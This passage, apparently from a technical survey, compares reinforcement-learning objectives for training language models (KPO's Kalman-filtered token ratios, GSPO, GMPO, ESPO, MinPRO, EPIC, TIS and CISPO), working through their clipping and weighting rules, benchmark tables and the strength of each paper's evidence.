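With so small a gain, the starting variance $P_0$ affects much of the response. The figures below are for $Q/V = 0.000001$, and the last column is the weight that the starting value of 0 still has in the estimate after 1,000 tokens:

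| Starting variance | Gain at token 1 | At token 100 | At token 1,000 | Weight of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 65% |
| Steady value | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 37% |
| Equal to $V$ | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.1% |

If the filter starts with a variance near zero, the filtered ratios stay close to 1 for hundreds of tokens, regardless of the data. If it starts with a variance of $V$, it computes roughly a plain average of all tokens so far, so the first few ratios get almost no smoothing. Two developers who both set $Q/V$ to 0.000001 could therefore train on noticeably different weights if they chose different starting variances.

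He and colleagues list speed as a limitation, because the filter has to process tokens in order. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the gains are known in advance, which makes the filter a linear recurrence that graphics processors can compute in parallel.

Lag is a more serious limitation. When the drift rises steadily, an exponential average trails it by about $1/K$ tokens, which is 1,000 tokens at the strongest setting. Training starts only after the response is complete, so a Kalman smoother, the standard two-sided version of the filter, could also use later tokens and avoid most of the lag.

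### Is there a slow drift to find?

The filter can be useful only if the log ratios contain a slow component. He and colleagues applied it to the ratios they had recorded at step 100 of the GRPO run and compared the sequences before and after:

| Measurement | Raw | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Average run above 1 | 1.64 tokens | 120 tokens |
| Average run below 1 | 1.57 tokens | 135 tokens |
| Positions where the state changes | 43% | 1% |
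| Share of energy at low frequencies | 12% | 98% |
| Variance over the whole response | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Variance within 50-token windows | 0.15 | 0.00001 |

We would expect the filtered ratios, which the paper describes as structurally coherent, to be smooth whether or not a slow drift exists, because a long moving average smooths any input, including noise with no structure. If the input were white noise with a variance of 0.19, the strongest filter would reduce the variance to about 0.0001, which matches the measured value. The filtered noise would also change sign at about 1.4% of positions, close to the reported 1%.

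The filtered variance limits the size of any slow drift. A signal that changes over thousands of tokens would pass through the filter almost intact, so its variance can't be much more than 0.0001. That is about 0.05% of the raw variance and corresponds to typical drifts of 1% in the ratio. The limit doesn't apply to a constant shift over a whole response, which adds nothing to the variance within that response, or to changes over tens of tokens, which the filter averages out.

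The raw ratios may have some structure on that shorter scale. If they were white noise, the variance within 50-token windows would be 0.186, but the measured value is 0.15, so the average ratio seems to vary between windows more than chance would explain. But even if the window averages were independent, that much variation would leave a variance of about 0.001 after filtering, which is ten times the reported value. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the raw figures describe ratios and the filtered ones describe logs.

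Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for local structure in *TRIAGE*, a study of engine mismatch. They ran both generation and the trainer's forward calculations in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, which makes the two disagree more. They divided each below-average response into 64-token segments and marked tokens to which the trainer gave a much lower probability than the engine had (more than about 21% lower for Qwen3-4B). Shortly before training failed, the worst 5% of segments held 25.7% of the marked tokens for Qwen3-4B, compared with 18.2% after they shuffled the marks at random within each response. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 25.0% and 18.5%.

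Large disagreements therefore cluster, and in an exploratory test, segments with many of them followed one another 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as in random order. However, the clustering is moderate, and the study covers only one direction of engine mismatch, with one update per batch, so there was no drift from reusing batches. The results also suggest using a filter with a much shorter memory than KPO's. With a gain of 0.001, a 64-token segment moves the estimate by only 6% of the difference between the segment's average and the previous estimate. Li and colleagues found that averaging over whole responses almost completely hid the problem. Among Qwen3-4B responses with at least one badly affected segment, 97% had an average log gap with an absolute value below 0.05.

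### Results on mathematics problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on the DAPO math problems. Each batch had 32 prompts with eight responses each, of up to 4,096 tokens per response. The trainer made four updates per batch, as in the run they had measured, so the filter could change the ratios only in the last three.

They tested two versions of KPO. The clipped version used $Q/V = 0.000001$ and removed gradients outside a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004. The unclipped version used $Q/V = 0.0001$ and no limits. The baselines were GRPO, GSPO and GMPO, another method based on geometric means. Scores are the average accuracy over 16 answers to each problem, and the last row is the mean of the six above it:

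| Benchmark | GRPO | GMPO | GSPO | KPO, unclipped | KPO, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 34.8% | 37.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.1% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 33.8% | 36.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.4% | 76.6% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| MATH500 | 85.7% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Minerva | 38.7% | 38.5% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.6% | 49.3% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
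| Mean | 49.5% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 57.3% |

Both versions beat GSPO on every benchmark, the clipped one by an average of 5.1 points. During training, GRPO's reward collapsed, GSPO and GMPO levelled off, and the clipped KPO runs kept improving to the end. Their entropy also stayed relatively high, so the model kept trying varied solutions.

These differences are probably not just luck in sampling the answers. Each AIME set has 30 problems, which gives 480 answers per method, so the standard error of a difference between two methods is at most about 3 points. The gaps between GSPO and clipped KPO are 5.2 and 7.7 points. This ignores variation between training runs, which can be larger. The curves are averages over several runs, but the benchmark table has no error bars.

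Much of the gain came from solving the same problems more often. On AMC 2023, GSPO and clipped KPO each solved 38 of the 40 problems at least once, but clipped KPO's average accuracy was 12 points higher. On AIME 2024, GSPO solved 18 of the 30 problems at least once and clipped KPO solved 19. On AIME 2025, GSPO solved 15 and clipped KPO solved 18.

The evidence comes from one small model and only from mathematics. The data were at most three updates old, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long delays of asynchronous training, where a correction would matter most. GRPO's scores are also a weak baseline if they come from late in its run, after the reward had collapsed.

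### Nearly equal weights and a tight clip

Even if the gains are real, the importance weights can't explain much of them, because the filtered ratios are so close to 1 that multiplying gradients by them changes little. A variance of 0.0001 means that they typically differ from 1 by about 1%, compared with 44% for the raw ratios. In the unclipped version, white noise would leave a standard deviation of about 3%.

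Unclipped KPO is therefore close to an unweighted policy gradient, unless the gradient also passes through the filter. It still beat GRPO, GMPO and GSPO on all six benchmarks. The natural control would be a run with every weight set to 1, but He and colleagues didn't include one. They also didn't compare the filter with an ordinary moving average, which is almost equivalent to it.

The clipped version has a larger effect because of the tokens it removes. Its limits are the same as GSPO's, about 500 times tighter than GRPO's 0.2. *SAEPO* (2026) explains that GSPO's limits must be much tighter because GSPO averages over the response. But the filtered ratios vary by far more than these limits allow. In the GRPO data, 35% of them were above the range and 43% were below it. If the direction of a token's drift were unrelated to its advantage, clipping would remove between 35% and 43% of the tokens,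 whereas GRPO removed about 0.15%.

KPO and GRPO therefore differ in both the weights and the share of clipped tokens. GRPO with a much tighter clipping range might also have stayed stable, or it might have stopped learning early.

The filter's memory also means that one unusual token can cause many later tokens to be clipped. Suppose every ratio in a good response is 1 except for a single token with a ratio of 3. At a gain of 0.001, that token raises the filtered ratio to 1.0011, which is above the upper limit of 1.0004. The estimate then takes about 1,000 tokens to fall back into range, which can be a quarter of a long response, and clipping removes all of those tokens' terms from the objective. In real responses, fluctuations in other tokens' ratios would shorten or lengthen this period, but their effects also last for many tokens.

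GSPO is the fairest comparison for KPO because both methods use the same limits and average log ratios. The main difference is that GSPO clips whole responses, whereas KPO can clip just part of one. KPO clipped fewer tokens than GSPO, so its advantage could come from choosing better which tokens to keep or from using more of the data. A control that removed the same share of tokens at random would help tell these apart.

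He et al. also varied the amount of smoothing. The strongest smoothing, with $Q/V$ at 0.000001, gave the highest training reward, and the middle setting did slightly worse. With the weakest smoothing, at 0.01, the reward was much lower and declined in the second half of training. They take this as evidence that smoothing improves stability.

The trend supports removing most of the variation between token ratios, but it isn't evidence specifically for a slowly varying drift. The best setting was the smallest $Q$ tested, and an even smaller one might have done better. At $Q = 0$ the drift is modeled as constant, and the filter just averages all its inputs so far, as Xia and Li note for rewards. If the initial variance is also zero, the data have no effect and the filter returns 1 for every token.

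If the clipping limits stayed the same, changing the amount of smoothing also changed how easily the ratios could exceed them. White noise would give the filtered ratios a standard deviation of 1%, 3% and 10% at the three settings, from strongest to weakest smoothing, against limits of 0.03% and 0.04%. We would expect weaker smoothing to cause more clipping. The middle setting did clip more tokens than the strongest, but the weakest clipped relatively few. He and colleagues found this surprising and tentatively attribute it to errors in the estimate. The runs also differed in how much data they used, so it is hard to draw conclusions about smoothing from them.

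Their advice for other systems is also untested. They suggest a larger $Q$ for mixture-of-experts models and for training with engine mismatch, because the ratios may then fluctuate faster. A larger $Q$ means less smoothing, which makes sense if the underlying drift changes faster. But if rounding errors cause the fluctuations, $V$ should be larger instead, which means more smoothing.

### Which tokens receive the gradient

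A filter can change how credit is shared among tokens even if all the ratios are close to 1. The log-probability of token $s$ affects its own filtered ratio and those of all later tokens. KPO's pseudocode computes the filter from the current policy's log-probabilities and contains no step that stops gradients from passing through it. Software that follows the pseudocode literally would multiply token $s$'s gradient, apart from the advantage, by

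$$c_s = \sum_{t=s}^{T} K(1-K)^{t-s}\, \tilde r_t \;\approx\; 1 - (1-K)^{T-s+1},$$

where the approximation sets every filtered ratio to 1. A token near the start has many later tokens through which it can receive credit, but the last token has only its own term, with a factor of $K$. In the five-token example, the first token gets 0.43 and the fifth 0.11.

In a response of 1,000 tokens with $Q/V = 0.000001$ and no clipping, the factors are:

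| Token | Filter starts at its steady variance | Filter starts at variance $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| 500th | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| 900th | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The model would then learn mostly from the opening of its response and hardly at all from the end, where the answer appears. Longer responses would lose a smaller share of their gradient. At 4,000 tokens and a steady start, the middle token has a factor of 0.86, but the last 100 tokens average only about 0.05. The same weighting would apply to the first portion of each batch, so the method would differ from an ordinary policy gradient even on fresh data. Clipping would also no longer act on individual tokens. When a filtered ratio is out of range, clipping removes its gradient for every token that contributed to it, but the token at that position can still receive gradient through later terms.

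GSPO doesn't have this imbalance, although its gradient also passes through an average. Each token contributes equally to the response's ratio, so each token's gradient is multiplied by the same factor.

A developer can avoid the problem by treating the filtered ratio as a constant and letting the gradient pass only through each token's own log-probability. Because *SAEPO* gives different advantages to different tokens, it uses a token-wise form of GSPO that works this way. In KPO, this change would make all the factors close to 1 before clipping. For a given policy, the two versions would have the same filtered ratios and loss values, but they would train the model on different parts of its responses. If the reported runs did not treat the ratio as a constant, some of the improvement might come from training less on the final tokens.

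### Other uses of the filter

There seems to be no independent replication of KPO. Other papers on reinforcement learning use Kalman filters for rewards and baselines. The filter's assumptions fit better there, because a response's score is a noisy measurement of the policy's average score, which changes gradually during training.

Xia and Li used the filter to normalise rewards in two small control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and report faster learning than with the usual running mean and standard deviation. One of their versions updates the noise variance from recent errors:

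$$V_t = 0.9\,V_{t-1} + 0.1\,(z_t - \hat\rho_{t-1})^2,$$

where $z_t$ is now the observed return and $\hat\rho_{t-1}$ the previous estimate of its average. Applied to token ratios, this rule would make the filter less responsive just after a spike, which KPO's fixed gain can't do.

*EVPO* (2026) treats choosing a baseline for language-model training as the same kind of problem. A trained network and the average score of the batch both estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt, and the best combination gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller error. If the network's error variance is $P_A$ and the batch average's is $P_B$, the batch average gets a weight of $P_A/(P_A + P_B)$. EVPO estimates the relative reliability of the two from the training data, whereas He and colleagues chose KPO's noise settings by hand.

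## Should the ratio be pooled over the whole response or the prefix?

KPO averages ratios over roughly the last thousand tokens at its strongest setting. GSPO averages over the whole response, and several newer methods summarise all the ratios up to the current token. All of them replace erratic token ratios with steadier values. In the tests so far, the choice of average has mattered less than which gradients the clipping rule removes.

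### One ratio per response

Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO after GRPO runs on large models collapsed and did not recover, even when the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute these collapses to GRPO's per-token importance ratio. They argue that importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, but training draws only one token from each next-token distribution, so the ratio adds noise without correcting the mismatch. They also argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

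GSPO therefore gives a response of $T$ tokens a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_t\Big).$$

This ratio takes the token ratio's place in PPO's clipped objective. While it is within the limits, the response contributes

$$\frac{s\,A}{T}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so all its tokens have equal weight. If $s$ passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the whole response drops out of the update.

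The single-sample argument is weak because it would also apply to a ratio for each response. Long responses hardly ever repeat, and the averaging takes place over the batch. The argument about the unit of reward is better, but it supports a different ratio from GSPO's. When every token receives the final score, the exact weight is the full product of the token ratios, and GSPO takes the $T$-th root of that product. In the earlier example, where each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, GSPO's ratio is 1.01 instead of about 21,000. Zheng and colleagues take the root to reduce variance and to let one clipping range suit responses of any length. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is no longer an unbiased correction.

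### Why the limits are so narrow

GSPO's clipping limits in the original experiments were 0.9997 and 1.0004, while GRPO's were 0.8 and 1.27. Averaging the log token ratios explains most of the difference. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean over 4,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.0008.

The expected log ratio is also below zero for text from the sampling policy. It equals minus the KL divergence per token, which is 0.00125 in this model. A typical response therefore has $s \approx 0.9988$, which is below the lower limit. Nearly 90% of responses would fall below that limit and 2% above the upper one. If drift were unrelated to the advantage, clipping would remove most responses with negative advantages and almost none with positive advantages.

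In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but a much tighter limit on drift could also help, regardless of the weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports the second explanation. In its test on mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reward curves for GSPO's clipping with and without the weight $s$ mostly overlapped, as we would expect when $s$ is so close to 1.

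The original comparison used a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO did better than GRPO on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks with the same computation. It also trained stably without routing replay, which GRPO needed. After a single update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed. Such changes disturb individual token ratios but barely move their mean over thousands of tokens.

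### A burst of drift in the middle

An average over the whole response doesn't show where the drift occurred. Suppose a bad response has 1,000 tokens, and every token has a ratio of 1 except tokens 401 to 410, which have a ratio of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.993, so GSPO discards the whole response, including the first 400 tokens, whose probabilities haven't changed since sampling.

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mean but clips each token's ratio before averaging. The upper limit, $e^{0.4}$ or 1.49, applies only when the advantage is positive, and the lower limit, $e^{-0.4}$ or 0.67, only when it is negative. In the example, the ten burst tokens lose their gradients and enter the mean as 0.67 instead of 0.5. The other 990 tokens keep a weight of 0.996.

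ESPO forms several averages within each response. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ESPO*, group tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction, so a group can contain tokens from all over the response. Each group has its own geometric mean and its own clipping range, which is wider where the entropy is higher. Suppose the 200 most uncertain tokens form one group and include the burst. That group has a mean of 0.966. With two groups, an entropy of 1 and the paper's settings, the limit is about 0.0008 from 1, so ESPO removes those 200 tokens and keeps the other 800 at a weight of 1. (The printed formula also multiplies the group's mean by the token's own ratio, which would bring the noise back. The example assumes that this is a slip and follows GSPO's form.)

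| Method | Tokens 1–400 | Tokens 401–410 | Tokens 411–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | removed | 1 |
| GSPO | removed | removed | removed |
| GMPO | 0.996 | removed | 0.996 |
| ESPO, uncertain tokens | removed | removed | removed |
| ESPO, other tokens | 1 | none in the burst | 1 |
| Prefix ratio, unclipped | 1 | 0.5 falling to 0.001 | 0.001 |

The prefix ratio, which is exact when each token has its own advantage, separates the text before the burst from the text after it. The current policy would almost never write the burst, so it would almost never reach the last 590 tokens. GRPO and GMPO still train on those tokens at nearly full strength, even though Tian and colleagues traced collapse to text of this kind in their masking experiments. GSPO removes those tokens but also removes the harmless opening.

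For a good response with the same ratios, none of these methods clips anything. GSPO and GMPO give every token a weight of 0.993, so the burst has almost no effect on the update.

### Does the kind of pooling matter?

GMPO scored 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher than GRPO on average across five mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues also compared clipping by token, clipping by response and no clipping, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight updates per batch. Average accuracy was 52.7%, 52.6% and 52.3%, respectively. Clipping by response limited the full product of the token ratios to between 0.67 and 1.49. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this keeps the geometric mean within 0.0004 of 1, much like GSPO's limits. These results don't show that one level of clipping is better, since the model gave only one answer to each problem and a single AIME problem changes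 that benchmark's score by 3.3 points.

Sheng and colleagues compared more methods, on four Qwen3 base models. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 14B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 22.8% | 34.9% | 41.1% | 33.2% |
| GSPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 41.4% | 33.4% |
| GMPO | 20.5% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 32.7% |
| CISPO | 23.0% | 35.1% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| ESPO | 23.6% | 35.2% | 44.8% | 42.5% |

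ESPO clearly beat both methods that average over whole responses. But CISPO, which caps each token's ratio and doesn't pool, came within 0.1 points of ESPO on two models. On the mixture-of-experts model, ESPO scored 35.3% when its groups were used with GSPO's fixed limits, and 32.4% when its adaptive limits were used without groups. Most of the gain over GSPO appeared only when groups and adaptive limits were combined, so the gain isn't evidence for pooling by entropy alone.

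Researchers are still working on finer groups. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes using ESPO to train a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters, after a reproduction of GSPO suggested that equal token weights limited learning. *HISPO* (2026) uses entropy to divide a response into segments.

### The smallest earlier ratio

MinPRO, the method by Lei and colleagues, uses only the current token and those before it. The weight is

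$$w_t = r_t \cdot \min_{i<t} r_i,$$

with a factor of 1 for the first token and a cap of 5 on the weight. No token loses its gradient through clipping. In the burst example, the first 400 tokens have a weight of 1, the first burst token 0.5, the other nine 0.25 and everything afterwards 0.5. The sign of the advantage makes no difference.

MinPRO uses the smallest earlier ratio because a very small ratio marks a point where the current policy would probably have written something else. Taking the minimum keeps that information without multiplying thousands of ratios. However, the minimum can be the same whether one earlier token became unlikely or ten did, and it barely reflects gradual drift. If 1,000 tokens have each become 1% less likely, the prefix ratio at the end is 0.00004, but MinPRO's weight is 0.98. The smallest ratio also usually belongs to a rare token and may partly reflect engine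 mismatch.

MinPRO also makes the weights much smaller. The exact prefix ratio averages 1 at every position, but on data 64 to 79 updates old, MinPRO's average weight was 0.25 in the first tenth of the response and 0.20 in the last, while CISPO's was about 1 throughout. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients, would cancel much of a uniform reduction, but not the differences between tokens and responses. Lei and colleagues didn't run CISPO with its weights reduced to the same average, so it is unclear how much of MinPRO's advantage comes from the prefix information.

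They tested MinPRO and M2PO with the same buffer delays as the other three methods, and also trained a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, by the number of updates since sampling:

| Method | 8B, 0–15 | 8B, 32–47 | 8B, 64–79 | 14B, 32–47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 51.6% |
| GSPO | 59.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 61.7% |
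| M2PO | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| MinPRO | 59.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 62.6% |

MinPRO still reached 57.3% on data 128 to 143 updates old and 57.2% on data 256 to 271 updates old, though no other method was tested at those ages. On the 8B model, the main difference is between the two methods that clip at fixed limits, GRPO and GSPO, and the other three. Of those three, CISPO and MinPRO keep every token, while M2PO adapts how many unstable tokens it filters out. MinPRO leads M2PO by only 0.5 to 1.4 points on stale data.

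Such small leads are uncertain. Random variation in the sampled answers alone gives a standard error of up to about 0.6 points for the difference between two of these averages, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Lei and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint on the same seven benchmarks, which favours runs whose scores swing widely. MinPRO's training reward was higher and steadier throughout, which is better evidence of stability than the final scores. On the 8B model, MinPRO didn't solve a wider range of problems than CISPO. With 128 attempts per problem on three competition benchmarks, it solved 77.2% at least once, compared with 78.3% for CISPO.

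### The prefix average is a Kalman filter

Lei and colleagues also replaced the minimum with other summaries of the prefix, and one of these happens to be a special case of KPO's filter. Set the process noise $Q$ to zero and make the starting variance very large compared with the measurement noise $V$. The first gain is then 1, so the estimate equals the first log ratio and its variance becomes $V$. The second gain is $V/(V+V) = 1/2$, the third is 1/3, and in general

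$$K_t = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \hat\rho_t = \hat\rho_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,(z_t - \hat\rho_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log r_i .$$

Taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the ratios up to token $t$. This makes the experiment the nearest thing to an independent test of KPO's causal smoothing. All the runs used Qwen3-8B-Base and data 64 to 79 updates old:

| Weight | Average accuracy |
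|---|---|
| Token ratio times the smallest earlier ratio (MinPRO) | 58.3% |
| Geometric mean of the prefix | 57.3% |
| Token ratio alone (CISPO) | 56.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of the prefix | 54.0% |
| Product of the prefix (prefix ratio) | 52.7% |

Smoothing did 0.7 points better than the token ratio alone and 1.0 point worse than the minimum, but both differences are too small to rely on without repeated runs. The arithmetic mean did clearly worse, probably because large ratios dominate it. A single ratio of 100 among 99 ratios of 1 raises the arithmetic mean to 1.99 but the geometric mean only to 1.05. This supports KPO's choice to average logarithms.

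The geometric mean also stays close to 1 after the first few tokens. Even with a standard deviation of 0.2 per log ratio, its typical value later in a response is 0.98. The run was therefore close to training on very old data with no importance weights. It did at least as well as CISPO. GSPO scored 48.2% at the same staleness, although its ratio would also be close to 1. Most of that 9-point gap must come from GSPO's clipping at 0.998 and 1.002, or from the way it averages the loss by response instead of by token.

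The setup was quite different from the one He and colleagues used for KPO:

| | KPO | Prefix geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Updates since sampling | 0–3 | 64–79 |
| Longest response | 4,096 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Memory of the average | about 100 or 1,000 tokens | the whole prefix |
| Limits | none, or 0.9997 to 1.0004 with clipping | cap of 5, no clipping |
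| Gain over a token-ratio method | 5.2 or 7.8 points over GRPO | 0.7 points over CISPO |

Part of the difference in gains comes from the baselines, since GRPO collapsed in the KPO experiments and CISPO was a strong competitor here. A prefix average also responds more slowly to new ratios as the response gets longer. By token 10,000, a new ratio has a weight of only 1/10,000, so the test doesn't show whether an average weighted toward recent tokens would detect useful local drift.

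### Clipping by prefix divergence

EPIC uses the same geometric mean as its weight but decides which tokens to clip from the full prefix ratio $R_t$. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, start from the fact that $R_t$ averages 1 under the sampling policy, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_t - 1 - \log R_t\big] = \mathrm{KL},$$

the divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes. The quantity in brackets is zero at $R_t = 1$ and rises on both sides. EPIC allows it to reach $t\delta/\bar p_t$, where $\bar p_t$ is the geometric mean of the sampling policy's token probabilities so far, and $\delta$ is 0.0005 for falling ratios and 0.002 for rising ones. If $\bar p_t$ is 0.8, the permitted range for $R_t$ is 0.69 to 1.9 at the 100th token and 0.25 to 5.1 at the 1,000th.

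In the bad response with the burst, EPIC keeps the first 401 tokens and removes the last 599, because $R_t$ falls below the limit at the second burst token. Of the clipping methods here, only EPIC and CTPO (Zhang and colleagues' prefix-ratio method) would keep the opening and remove the text after the burst. Unlike PPO's rule, EPIC also removes tokens from a bad response when the prefix has become much more likely.

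The accompanying proof of improvement assumes exact advantages and uses the full prefix ratio as the weight. The trained objective uses group-normalised final scores and the geometric mean instead, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

EPIC's experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch, and the main results average three random seeds. Mean accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 39.3% for EPIC, 35.5% for DAPO, 34.0% for CTPO, 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO. The baselines used their published clipping limits, which may not have suited this setup. The listed settings for DAPO and GRPO differed only in the upper limit, which was 1.28 for DAPO and 1.2 for GRPO, yet their scores were almost 7 points apart. Because the scores are so sensitive to one limit, we can't tell from the ranking which ratio is best.

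EPIC's weight probably contributed little to the result. The average prefix had changed in probability by about a factor of two, which puts the geometric mean within 0.02% of 1 halfway through a response of 9,000 tokens, a typical length here. Li and colleagues also tried the prefix ratio itself as the weight, with the same clipping rule. Final accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 31.3% with the prefix ratio and 33.3% with the geometric mean. The direction agrees with the test by Lei and colleagues, but each score comes from only 240 answers, so the standard error of the difference is about 4 points.

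The study also provides evidence on the claim that GSPO makes routing replay unnecessary. GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28 scored 34.0% without replay and 36.4% and 36.8% with two forms of it, while EPIC scored 38.1% without replay. GSPO scored 32.8% in the main comparison, lower than all of these. Developers have not settled on one approach. Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld used GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clipped individual tokens.

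## Can extreme weights be capped or damped instead of dropped?

PPO, GRPO and GSPO control drift by setting some gradients to zero. Other methods keep every token but limit its weight. The simplest is a cap, which reduces large ratios to a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Newer methods reduce extreme weights gradually, because a sudden cut-off may waste data and destabilise training. Both kinds have beaten GRPO and GSPO in some tests, but the papers that introduced the gradual methods didn't compare them with a hard limit of similar strength.

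### Capping the engine factor

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS) to correct for engine mismatch. The trainer recomputes the old probabilities and uses the ordinary PPO or GRPO objective, but multiplies each token's term by a capped engine factor:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}},\, C\right)\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

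This is Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective with the first ratio capped at $C$. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for $C$.

The cap affects only large ratios, which arise when the engine samples a token that it gave a low probability and the trainer gives a much higher one. In the worst disagreements that Yao and colleagues found, the engine gave a token a probability of 1 and the trainer gave it 0. The ratio is then 0, so the token contributes nothing to the update with or without a cap.

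April 2026 slides for *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* compare TIS with three alternatives, using PPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics. Only TIS worked consistently. Leaving out the engine factor could make entropy collapse, and using the total ratio inside PPO's objective let engine noise trigger the clip before any update. The most direct evidence for the cap is that an uncapped engine factor amplified gradient noise and made training unstable.

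TIS helps more when the mismatch is larger. It improved training of Qwen2.5-32B, where the two probabilities of a token could differ by as much as 1. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the differences were smaller, it didn't always help, but it did no harm.

TIS also makes low-precision generation practical. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used 8-bit formats to speed up response generation, which took about 70% of training time in their 32-billion-parameter setup. Accuracy dropped significantly without TIS, but with TIS it matched that of BF16 generation with TIS and exceeded that of BF16 generation without it. NVIDIA also found that FP8 generation with TIS matched the validation accuracy of BF16 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In the VeXact experiments, rejecting whole responses worked better with TIS than without it.

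### Capping the staleness factor

The company MiniMax introduced CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization) in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Each token contributes

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\right) A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The trainer treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient passes only through the log-probability. It sets no lower limit on the ratio and drops no tokens.

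MiniMax designed CISPO after finding that GRPO's clipping removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a point where the reasoning changes direction. The model rarely used these words at first, so their ratios rose quickly, and after the first of the 16 updates on each batch, clipping excluded them from the other 15. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, did not help enough.

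CISPO differs from PPO in three cases. Suppose the cap is 2:

| Token | Weight with PPO clipping | Weight with CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good response, ratio 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bad response, ratio 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Bad response, ratio 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

CISPO's cap limits the large weights that PPO allows in bad responses. But CISPO has no trust region, so it keeps lowering the probability of bad tokens that have already become much less likely.

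TIS and CISPO cap different ratios. Suppose the engine sampled a token with probability 0.02, the trainer's copy of the old weights gives it 0.10, and the current policy gives it 0.05. The engine factor is 5, the staleness factor is 0.5, and the total ratio is 2.5. With a cap of 2, the weights are:

| Method | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Total ratio, uncapped | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| TIS | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0, removed by PPO's clip |
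| CISPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cap on the total ratio | 2 | 2 |

CISPO doesn't correct for the engine factor when the trainer recomputes the old probabilities. MiniMax had to deal separately with a precision mismatch between its training and inference software, which had stopped the reward from growing. Papers use the method names loosely. For example, the baseline called TIS in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) is the CISPO update.

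When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems, CISPO outperformed GRPO and matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. MiniMax also used CISPO to train M1, which has 456 billion parameters, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an adapted version of the algorithm. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the algorithms from the previous year. But CISPO collapsed in Lei and colleagues' experiments, so capping the weights of individual tokens doesn't guarantee stability.

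### A soft gate on each token

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replaced the cut-off with a smooth curve. Their method, SAPO, maximises $f(r_t)A_t$ for each token, where

$$f(r) = \frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r-1)\big)$$

and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Differentiating gives the weight on the token's gradient:

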